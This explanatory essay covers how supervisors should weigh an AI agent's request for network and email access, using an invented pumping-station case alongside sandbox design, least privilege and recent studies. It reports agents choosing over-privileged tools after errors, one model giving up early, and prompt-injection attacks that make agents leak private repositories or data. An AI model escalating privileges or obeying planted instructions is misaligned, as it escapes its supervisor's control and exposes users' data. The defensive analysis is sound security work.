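# When an AI agent asks for network access: least privilege, approval and the supervisor's answer

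## An agent's request to contact former colleagues

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or email. Its supervisor, the person or team that assigns the work, normally decides in advance which files the agent may change and which parts of the network it may reach. A long task can require more access than the supervisor planned for. The agent may then make an access request, asking to do something its permissions do not allow, and the supervisor has to answer.

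A request for network access is partly a matter of convenience, since an agent that lacks information works more slowly or guesses. It is also a matter of governance, because the answer settles what an AI system may do and on whose authority. Both concerns arise in the following invented case, in which an agent wants to email people who once worked on its project.

### The pumping-station case

An engineering company gives its agent six weeks to redesign a pumping station's control software, which starts and stops the pumps as the water level changes. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The sandbox contains the old code, the drawings, the test records and the logs of earlier stages. It has no outbound network access, so programs inside it cannot open connections to the outside.

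In the second week, the agent finds a rule in the old code that nothing in the files explains. After a pump stops, the software waits 90 seconds before letting it restart. The delay may be meant to keep the motor from overheating, in which case newer motors would allow a shorter one. Or it may be meant to let the water in the pipe come to rest, in which case a shorter delay could damage the pump or the pipe.

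The agent therefore asks the lead engineer, who is its supervisor, for email access to three former colleagues:

- a retired engineer, who wrote the old code;
- an engineer who tested the station when it opened and who now works for a competitor;
- an AI agent that a contractor runs, and with which the company's agent worked on an earlier stage of the project.

The agent explains the gap in the record and asks for access until the project ends. It does not say what it would write or which files it would attach. A human engineer in the same position would probably just call the former colleagues, and the lead engineer may well think a few emails are a small request.

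### Tool calls, sandboxes and outbound access

An agent uses a language model to choose its next step, but the model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen describes this arrangement in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex runs on the developer's own computer and manages a conversation between the user and a model in the cloud. The model may output an instruction for the harness to run the project's tests or edit a file.

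Each such instruction is a tool call. The harness carries it out and returns the result as text, the model reads the result and makes the next call, and this repeats until the task ends. When OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex, its standing instructions to the model listed things the model can do. The software developer Simon Willison quotes one of them in *openai/codex*: "emit function calls (e.g., shell commands, code edits)".

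Email would work the same way. The model would write an address and a message, the harness would pass both to a mail service, and the model would read any reply as text. So an agent with email can send information out, and the messages it receives can affect what it does next.

Without further limits, Wiesen explains, Codex has the real user's permissions and can do whatever that user can do on the machine. The sandbox removes most of these permissions. The operating system launches each command with the reduced set, and every program the command starts inherits it, so a script that the agent writes and runs is under the same limits as the agent's own commands. The limits hold even when the model misreads or ignores its instructions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives two reasons for using a sandbox. The user sees fewer approval prompts and can rely on enforced limits, not just the agent's intentions.

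That theory assumes that the sandbox is in place. GitLab, which hosts software projects and runs agents on them, limits those agents to a fixed set of network destinations plus the domains that a customer approves. But if the sandbox cannot start, the job by default still runs, with a warning in its log and no network limits. Customers can now choose a setting that makes the job fail instead. A supervisor who believes that an agent has no network access would do well to test it.

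Outbound network access lets programs inside the sandbox open connections to machines outside it. An agent can use such a connection to fetch a software library, read a manufacturer's manual or upload a file. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that blocking network access stops direct uploads, including attempts to smuggle out data that a command can read, but also stops legitimate downloads.

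Codex depends heavily on its network block to keep data from leaking, because its limits on reading are loose. Compilers and other build tools need files from all over the machine, so the standard settings let commands read widely, and the readable files may include some that contain passwords or access keys. The pumping-station sandbox contains only the project's files, so those are all the agent could send to anyone, though they may still be valuable to a competitor.

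"Email access" is a loose phrase, and it covers several permissions at once. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, a design for agents inside companies, has three independent layers that must all agree before an agent can act:

- the network rules must let traffic reach the service;
- the agent's login for that service must be valid and suitably limited;
- the agent's own rules must allow that category of action.

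For the pumping-station agent, this means a route to a mail server, a mailbox it may use, and a rule that lets it send messages as well as read them. Products already separate reading from acting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything in a connected app, and another that lets it read without asking.

The layers matter for the lead engineer because a network rule alone cannot confine the agent to three correspondents. The rule specifies which machines the agent can reach, and all outgoing mail passes through the same mail server. Once the sandbox lets the agent reach that server, the rule applies equally to mail for the retired engineer and mail for anyone else. A limit to three addresses has to come from the mail service or from the tool through which the agent uses it. The grant (the permissions the supervisor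 gives in answer to the request, with their scope, duration and conditions) can therefore be much narrower than the request, but it can also be much wider than the supervisor intended.

### Codex's default settings

Decisions about an agent's network access have become routine in 2026, as the settings of Codex show. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. Its sandbox mode determines what it can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and its approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. For a folder under version control, which records every change so that it can easily be undone, OpenAI recommends a preset that lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands within the project without asking. Codex must ask before it edits anything outside the project or runs a command that needs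 the network.

OpenAI also offers a version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, with a similar default. A setup phase first uses network access to install the software the task needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. Any passwords or keys the user supplied for setup are removed before the agent starts.

This version did not offer internet access as an option until June 2025. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison (2025) quotes the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that access was "off by default and there are complex tradeoffs". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists risks including stolen code or secrets and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them.

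A user who does turn access on can restrict it to a list of approved domains. The user can also allow only the request methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are mainly for fetching information, and block methods such as POST and DELETE, which submit or change something. An agent that only needs documentation can work within these limits, but the pumping-station agent could not, because it plans to ask someone a question and wait for the answer.

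In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox until a step requires something the sandbox forbids, such as a connection to a new address. Codex then pauses and, by default, asks the user to approve or deny the step. The user can instead choose a setting that sends eligible requests to a reviewer model, a second AI model that approves or denies them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. The agent goes ahead if the step is approved, but if it is denied, the agent is instructed to find a materially safer way or else stop and ask the user.

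Users can also set Codex never to ask for approval. Under one combination of settings, it works within the sandbox and can't take forbidden steps. Another option, "yolo" for short, removes the sandbox entirely, and OpenAI advises against it. Whether an agent can request access therefore depends on how someone set it up. The pumping-station agent can ask because its company set it up to stop at the boundary and make its case.

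OpenAI applies similar rules to its own staff. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it does not give Codex open-ended outbound access. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for domains on neither list. The sample configuration allows OpenAI's own domains and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. All three of the agent's contacts would be on neither list, so someone would have to decide whether to allow them.

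Other developers have built tools on the same pattern. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presented three prototypes that confine every command from Codex, Claude Code or Pi to the folders and network hosts that the user has allowed. One reason to set these limits in advance is to avoid approval fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless.

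The pumping-station request uses the same mechanism as a Codex prompt, but the decision is much harder. A Codex prompt usually concerns one command or one domain, and the user can often judge it from what is on the screen. The pumping-station request covers several weeks of correspondence with people outside the company, and the lead engineer cannot see in advance what anyone will write.

### What makes it a governance problem

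At present the agent can alter files in a sandbox, and the worst result is bad code that a person can still catch in review. If the supervisor approved the request, the agent could also use email to exchange information and to ask others to do things it cannot do itself. Under the principle of least privilege, a program or user should hold only the permissions its present task needs, so the agent should have email only if its task requires it, and only for as long as it does.

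The request also involves people and organisations that have not agreed to it. The retired engineer no longer works for the company and may not want to hear from it, especially not from its software. The other engineer now works for a competitor, which has its own interests. The contractor's agent answers to the contractor, which would bear the cost of the exchange and has its own rules about what its agent may disclose.

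An approval can also affect later requests. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, which means approving requests nobody has seen yet. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that a person separately approve each action that breaks the sandbox's isolation, such as a network connection. In a company, the effect can reach beyond a single session. If the lead engineer lets this agent write to a competitor's employee about a restart delay, the next team whose agent lacks a document can cite that approval to justify a similar request.

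## The principle of least privilege

Security engineers already had a rule for requests like the pumping-station agent's in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage if a program contains an error or an attacker takes control of it, because the program can do only what its permissions allow. Those permissions depend on what the job requires, not on how trustworthy the program or user is. The lead engineer could think the agent perfectly reliable and still refuse it email because the redesign doesn't need email.

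The 1975 paper listed eight design principles, as the later review *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* recounts. Three of the others bear directly on access requests:

- Deny by default. A system should refuse access unless someone has allowed it. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give the rule as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."
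- Check every access. The system must check each attempt to use each object, so that one approval does not become a pass for everything that follows.
- Require two keys for sensitive acts. The slides give the example of a missile, which is safer if two parties must agree to launch it.

The pumping-station agent has to ask because its sandbox denies outbound access by default. If the lead engineer approved the request, checking every access would mean checking each message's recipient as well as the agent's login on the first day. A message with a drawing attached might also need a second person's consent.

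An approval prompt is an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule is meant to give a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### Need-to-know, isolation and autonomy

People often use "least privilege" loosely to mean any kind of restriction. Separating it from three related ideas is useful here because the email request involves all of them.

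Need-to-know limits what a person may learn, whereas least privilege also limits what a person or program may do. For example, the agent needs to know all of the old code but doesn't need to alter the original copy. With email, need-to-know applies mostly to the recipients. The retired engineer wrote the old code and would learn little from a question about it, but the engineer who works for a competitor doesn't need to know anything about the new design.

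Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. Isolation doesn't guarantee least privilege, because a well-sealed compartment can still contain far more than the task requires. They use "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program read data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Confinement fairly describes the agent's present position, but email access would end it by giving the agent a way to send data out.

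*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) found isolation faults in all four of the open-source agents it examined. Each agent put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, the working text from which the model chooses its next step. Giving an agent fewer permissions would limit the harm from that fault, but the agent would still read a stranger's text alongside its user's instructions.

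Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without asking. In Codex, the approval policy sets autonomy and the sandbox mode sets access. An agent with wide permissions may have to ask before each use, while one with narrow permissions may use them freely for weeks, as the pumping-station agent does now. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) instead applies the word to the authority that builds up when several agents' permissions combine, which is closer to the question of what an agent can bring about through others.

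### The confused deputy

The amount of permission a program holds is only part of the problem. It also matters on whose behalf the program is using it. The classic illustration comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article of 1988 about something that had happened some years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.
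2. The company wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so it had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX as well.
4. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output.
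5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw the licence and let the compiler write over the billing records.

The compiler had the right to access the billing file, though the customer did not. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

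The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have checked for the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and some users were allowed to write there. Tymshare then let programs declare which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

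Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The compiler would keep a ticket for the statistics file, and each customer would give it a ticket for their output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them.

A standing credential, a login or key that stays valid regardless of the task, puts an agent in the compiler's position. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the user who sets the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The service carries out the request because the credential is valid. They recommend checking at each tool call whether the action,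 for the current task, falls within what a person delegated.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a modern example. A user connects a coding agent to GitHub, where developers store and share code, with an ordinary access token. The agent can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, and only in that repository. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories, which the attacker couldn't access, and publish what it found.

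A token that could only read the one repository would have stopped this attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires the agent to write code, and the task after that might involve a different repository.

### Why agents are harder to limit

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program with a fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the list is too long. An agent's task comes as a request in ordinary language, with no such code to check, so someone or something has to work out the permissions from the request.

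In one example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab that the work is done. A person can easily see that the agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in the comment box, but not to touch anything else in the user's account. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The system could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Or it could extend the old permissions while the context still contains text written by strangers, some of which may be meant to influence which permissions are added.

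Some of an agent's needs also emerge only as it works. Pirch and colleagues describe this for skills, which are written guides that tell an agent how to do some kind of work. A skill doesn't fix the steps, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context. In the pumping-station case, even a careful list drawn up in the first week would have left out the reason for the 90-second delay, because nobody knew it was missing from the files.

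An agent handles many tasks, so permissions broad enough for all of them are broader than any one task needs. Ordinary automation already has this problem. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they used or needed.

Least privilege is in one respect easier to apply to agents than to employees. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could write a new list of permissions for every task. Noyan (2026) observes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent's tasks arrive as text that a program can read. A program could therefore write a new list for each task.

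### OpenAI's network policy for Codex

Most working systems are simpler than that. They use a fixed list and let the agent ask about everything the list doesn't cover, as OpenAI does in its own use of Codex. Its sample policy covers these destinations:

| Destination | What happens |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's sign-in service (login.microsoftonline.com) | Allowed |
| Addresses under openai.com | Allowed |
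| Programs on the same computer | Allowed |
| pastebin.com | Blocked |
| Any unfamiliar domain | Codex must get approval |

This setup denies access by default but provides a way to request exceptions. The blocked entry also rules out pastebin.com in advance, so a tired or hurried reviewer can't approve it by mistake.

The policy also limits web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so Codex can read published information without contacting the sites themselves. Similarly, OpenAI lets Codex list and view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, but the rule covers only those read-only commands. Administrators can set such requirements so that users cannot override them, and the logs can record which connections the network controls allowed or denied.

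The policy restricts access by destination, though, so Codex could reach the same addresses whether it was correcting a spelling mistake or rebuilding a payment system. Researchers have tried to improve on this by fitting permissions to the task.

### Permissions computed from the task

Before an agent starts, Noyan's system decides what the agent may do. It grants a permission only if the permission passes three separate checks. A fixed ceiling limits the permissions that each department's agents may hold. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. A set of prohibitions, taken from the company's written policy, rules out certain combinations. The agent has no part in the decision, so a compromised agent cannot persuade the system to grant it more permissions.

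To test this, Noyan used 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description had a label listing the minimum permissions the task required, from a set of 15 in three risk tiers. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

The two main candidates were RoBERTa-large, a fairly small text model that a company can run on its own machines, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic that got six worked examples instead of training. Both produced a confidence score for every permission. The system granted a high-risk permission only if its score reached 0.7. The thresholds for the two lower tiers were 0.5 and 0.3.

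| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that got at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

Noyan also measured how much unnecessary exposure each layer removed, counting a high-risk permission three times as heavily as a low-risk one. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure an agent would have with every permission, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The figure therefore means little without the rate of false denials.

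The prohibitions helped less, adding no measurable benefit when used with the classifier. When Noyan left the classifier out, they lowered the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Permissions to send email outside the company and to read databases together accounted for 51% of the remaining risk from the classifier's unneeded grants, again weighted by tier. When Noyan replaced the classifier's judgement on external email with a fixed allowlist, the share of tasks with a false denial fell from 21% to 18%. That is a difference of three tasks out of 100, so it is only weak evidence that a list of approved recipients works better than a prediction.

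The larger limitation is that the classifier's only input is the task description. It will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the description. It may also miss something the work turns out to require, because even an accurate description can be too brief. For example, "Redesign the pumping station's control software" doesn't indicate that someone will need to ask a retired engineer about a restart delay.

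### Tools filtered at each step

Permissions can also change as the work proceeds. The harness gives the model a list of the tools it may call, and can shorten that list from one step to the next. AgenTRIM restricts tools in this way, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). Progent, a related system, applies rules to individual tool calls. It can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

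Suppose the pumping-station agent had email, but the harness offered the sending tool only while the agent was writing to an approved contact. The agent would then lack that tool while reading an old test record, so it could not use it to follow an instruction hidden there. The difficulty is deciding when the agent has finished reading and has a good reason to write. If a model decides this from the same context, the same hidden instruction can mislead it.

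The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, are working on a version of least privilege for agents that browse the web. TecnoAndroid reports that the proposal separates permission to visit a site from permission to interact with it. A user could let an agent read pages but not click or type, or let it browse a shop but not move to an outside payment site. The browser would enforce the limit even if the agent concluded that it had permission to continue.

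Filters of this kind block disallowed tools whatever the model does, but they don't restrict its choice among the allowed ones. If the allowed tools include one that edits a single record and one that rewrites the whole database, the model still has to choose between them.

### Choosing among tools that all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this result, and its meaning depends on how Yang, Bu and colleagues set up the test.

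Each scenario had one task and six simulated tools. Three were ordinary, and three had wider powers or bypassed some safeguard. Any of the six could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed the powerful ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this. The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues made ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

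Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%.

Models mostly chose powerful tools in response to failure. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later ran the same scenarios with the errors switched off, and Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of them, compared with 70.4% with the errors on. Many models escalate when an ordinary tool fails, even if trying again would have worked, so the 30% figure does not mean that models start with the strongest tool available.

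General safety training did not reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried something cheaper, which was to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In one scenario the task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The standard personnel tool had the label "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that wrote directly to the database had "administer, cost 8/10". They ran eight models with these labels, with a written instruction to use the least privilege necessary and retry failed tools, with both, and with neither. The results for Qwen3.5-397B,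 a large open model, show the pattern best:

| What the model got | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate that Yang and colleagues had measured, but the model still used a powerful tool in nearly three-quarters of scenarios, so the labels mostly delayed that use. When the task was to publish an article, the model without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and escalated. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and got an error from each before escalating. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked.

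The effect came from the labels' content, not the extra text. Labels that gave each tool's response time in the same format did not reduce over-privileged choices on any of the eight models, and significantly increased them on two. Labels about privilege still helped two small models when nearly a third of the cost figures were random.

Even with both aids, this model used more power than it needed in about two out of five scenarios. The tools were simulated and the agents had only five turns, so the rates may not carry over to long projects. But the results are a good reason for a supervisor not to rely on an agent to restrain itself when choosing among its tools.

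### Privilege as a cost in planning

The labels are part of a larger proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and has a budget for obtaining more. While planning, it can see how much of the budget each extra permission would use. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy, and the organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations of permissions for every agent. Every permission above the baseline is a lease that expires. In their example, read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and write permission at most 20.

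The price per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one extra permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and increases if the agent has made many requests recently. The multiplier s grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The main forbidden combination has three parts: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a channel for sending things out or making changes outside. The value of s is 1.5 when the agent has one part and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses to grant the third part.

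A coding agent that has been reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, pays 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code of a public repository. Permission to write there would also give it an outside channel, raising s to 3 and the price to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that sees these prices has a reason to read first and ask to write only when it has a repair ready. In the worked example, this costs 93 units in all, and the agent holds write access for six minutes. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would cost 240 units.

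Another rule, which matters a great deal for email, is that once an agent has read sensitive data, that part of the combination stays with it for the rest of the session. This holds even after the permission to read has expired, because the information is still in the agent's context. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction made the agent request access to one private repository after another and try to publish while it still had that access. The system blocked this attempt and another after the access had ended. The ceiling stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could open and for how long.

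These numbers come from a short simulation whose settings were chosen to make the mechanism visible, so they don't show how a real agent would behave. The labelling experiment tested one part of the idea, prices without enforcement, and its results suggest that prices alone would not be enough. The guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the system that issues permissions. A forgotten password in a tool's settings could let the agent bypass that system.

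### Whether minimal access makes agents useless

One objection to least privilege is that an agent that is repeatedly refused access may be safe only because it does very little, and that a company that has to step in to help it every hour would have been better off without it.

Noyan's false-denial rates are the most direct measurement. Before running the tests, Noyan set a standard for company use: the system should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed, averaged over the 15 types. Neither classifier met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings. Claude Haiku got its false denials down to 10% only by granting permissions more freely, which lowered the share that were needed to about 70%. At its stricter settings, more than 90% of the permissions RoBERTa-large granted were needed, but it denied a needed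 permission in at least 21% of tasks.

A denied agent can be allowed to ask for access, so a denial need not end the task. If it did, the objection would be strong, because losing one task in five, or even one in ten, is a lot to give up for tidier permissions. When the agent can ask, the same figures give a rough idea of how often it would, and the burden shifts from failed tasks to the time and attention of the person or reviewer model that answers.

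In the labelling experiment, by contrast, the agents already had every permission they needed. Asking them to prefer less powerful tools usually did little harm to task completion. With both labels and instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 90.4% of its scenarios, compared with 96.0% with neither, while DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 66.7% to 82.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fell from 82.0% to 45.2% with labels alone, largely because it began calling tools that didn't exist.

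Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in the plain condition. Typically it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately left the powerful tools alone. Much of the lost work came from giving up early, and the remedy was to retry rather than to get more permission. The written instruction, which told it to retry, raised completion to 32.0%.

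So the objection applies to systems that deny access and offer no recourse. It is much weaker against a system in which the agent starts with narrow access, can ask for more, and is expected to try the means it already has.

### What the redesign needs

The lead engineer can apply the principle by writing down what the job requires before thinking about email at all.

| What the redesign needs | The least permission that provides it |
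|---|---|
| To understand the present system | Reading the old code, drawings, test records and logs |
| To produce new control software | Changing files in a working copy |
| To check the new software | Running tests and simulations in the sandbox |
| To know what the motors can stand | Reading the manufacturer's manual, which someone can copy into the sandbox |
| To know why the old software waits 90 seconds | An answer from someone who knows |

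The agent already has what the first three lines call for. A copied manual would meet the fourth need without network access. The last line reflects a real gap, but the entry should be an answer, since email is only one way to get it.

Under the definition Yang and colleagues use, a choice is over-privileged if a less powerful option would be sufficient and the agent has not yet ruled it out. Here, several less powerful options remain. The manual may say how long the motor must rest between starts. The drawings give the length and slope of the pipe, from which an engineer can estimate how long the water takes to settle. The lead engineer could also telephone the retired engineer. No one has to decide today, because the agent can keep the delay at 90 seconds for now, make it an adjustable setting and continue with the rest of the design.

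None of these is certain to work, whereas every ordinary tool was sufficient in the experiments' scenarios. A calculation can show that 90 seconds is long enough for the water to settle, but not that this was the reason for choosing 90 seconds. The retired engineer may be the only person who remembers the reason, and a good answer may lead to another question, so there is a fair argument for some exchange with him. That argument doesn't justify contact with three correspondents for the remaining four weeks. The agent has not explained why it needs to contact the engineer who now works for a competitor, or what the contractor's agent would know about a rule in code that the retired engineer wrote.

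The ceiling in the elastic proposal also weighs against giving the agent full email access. The agent has already read the company's sensitive project files. Email would add a channel to the outside and untrusted input from the replies, which would complete the forbidden combination. The system would therefore refuse full access, whatever the agent was willing to pay, unless the owner approved a specific exception. If a person sent the question and copied the reply into the sandbox, the agent would still have the sensitive files and read untrusted text, but it would have no means of sending the files to anyone.

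## What contact with outside people and agents adds to an agent's access

When the pumping-station agent reads a test record, the record doesn't change and nobody else does anything. An email to a former colleague can have further effects, because the person or program that receives it can act on it. The retired engineer might only answer the question, but he might also forward it to a friend or telephone the people who run the station. The agent's message could therefore lead to actions that the agent has no permission to take itself.

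Even reading a web page involves sending a request, and the address in that request can carry information. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, could pass stolen data to an attacker. But a website that hosts a manual usually just returns the page, while a person or an AI agent can respond to a request in ordinary language by doing something nobody planned for.

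### Permission and effective access

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from what they call its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to things it can reach directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs it may deal with.

Their example has two users, Alice and Bob, and a file that only Alice has permission to read. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even without permission. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send him messages, and her willingness to pass the text on. An administrator who checked only Bob's permissions would wrongly conclude that he can't read the file.

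"Authority" can also mean the right to make a decision, so "effective access" is a clearer name for the same idea. An agent's effective access is everything it can cause, including through people and programs that act on its messages. Miller's earlier definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones that separate what a program can do now from what it could eventually do.

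Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege calls for the least permission or the least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. Letting the agent email three people adds little to its permissions, but how much authority it adds depends on who those people are and what they can do.

Two Unix commands for copying a file show how a system can give a program more authority than its job needs. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. Current systems still run `cat` with all the user's permissions, but it could do this job with access to only those two files.

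An ordinary mail account is like the first command, because the agent can supply any address. A tool that sends messages only to the retired engineer is like the second. The fixed tool is safer, but it doesn't control where a message goes after the engineer receives it.

### How access spreads along connections

Lipton and Snyder gave a simple way to reason about later steps in their 1977 paper *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*. Their approach, now known as the take-grant model, represents a computer system as a graph. The points are users, programs and files, and each arrow between two points carries a list of rights, such as the right to read. Two special rights let other rights move:

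- If X has a take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- If X has a grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.

Further rules let a user or program create new points and give up rights. To see how a right can travel, suppose that the contractor keeps its records behind a key, and the key is in a folder:

company's agent —take→ contractor's agent —take→ folder —read→ records

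At the start, the company's agent has no right to the folder or the records. It uses its take right over the contractor's agent to acquire that agent's take right over the folder. It then uses that new right to acquire the folder's right to read the records. After these two steps it can read the records directly, and if it also had a grant right over someone else, it could give that person the same access.

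If a chain of take and grant rights connects parties that can all act, and they all cooperate, a right at one end can reach the other, whichever way the arrows in the graph point. Checking whether a given right could spread to a given user takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the check is practical even for a large system.

Email doesn't normally give the sender a take right over the recipient. A message can carry a right if it contains a password or a private link, but usually it carries only information. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extends the take-grant model to cover transfers of information. Bishop and Snyder call a transfer *de jure* when a user acquires the right to read something directly, and *de facto* when the user gets the information, usually as a copy from someone else, without necessarily being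 able to acquire that right. Under one of their four added rules, if a user can read a file and can write to you, the file's contents can reach you.

The sandbox gives good protection against *de jure* transfer of access rights. If the contractor's agent emailed a key to its records, the company's agent could not use it, because the network rules would block the connection. But the contractor's agent could, without any ill intent, paste the records into its reply, and the company's agent would then have them without needing the connection.

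### The pumping-station case as a graph

At present the agent has three permissions. It can read the project files, change a working copy of the code, and run programs in the sandbox. Suppose the lead engineer adds one more, which is to exchange email with the three former colleagues and nobody else. What that permission adds depends on the colleagues, so some assumptions about them are necessary:

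| Contact | What the contact knows or can read | What the contact can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retired engineer | Why the old software waits 90 seconds | Ask the station's operators to change the delay on the running pumps |
| Engineer at the competitor | Results of the opening tests; the competitor's internal files | Show messages to the competitor's design staff |
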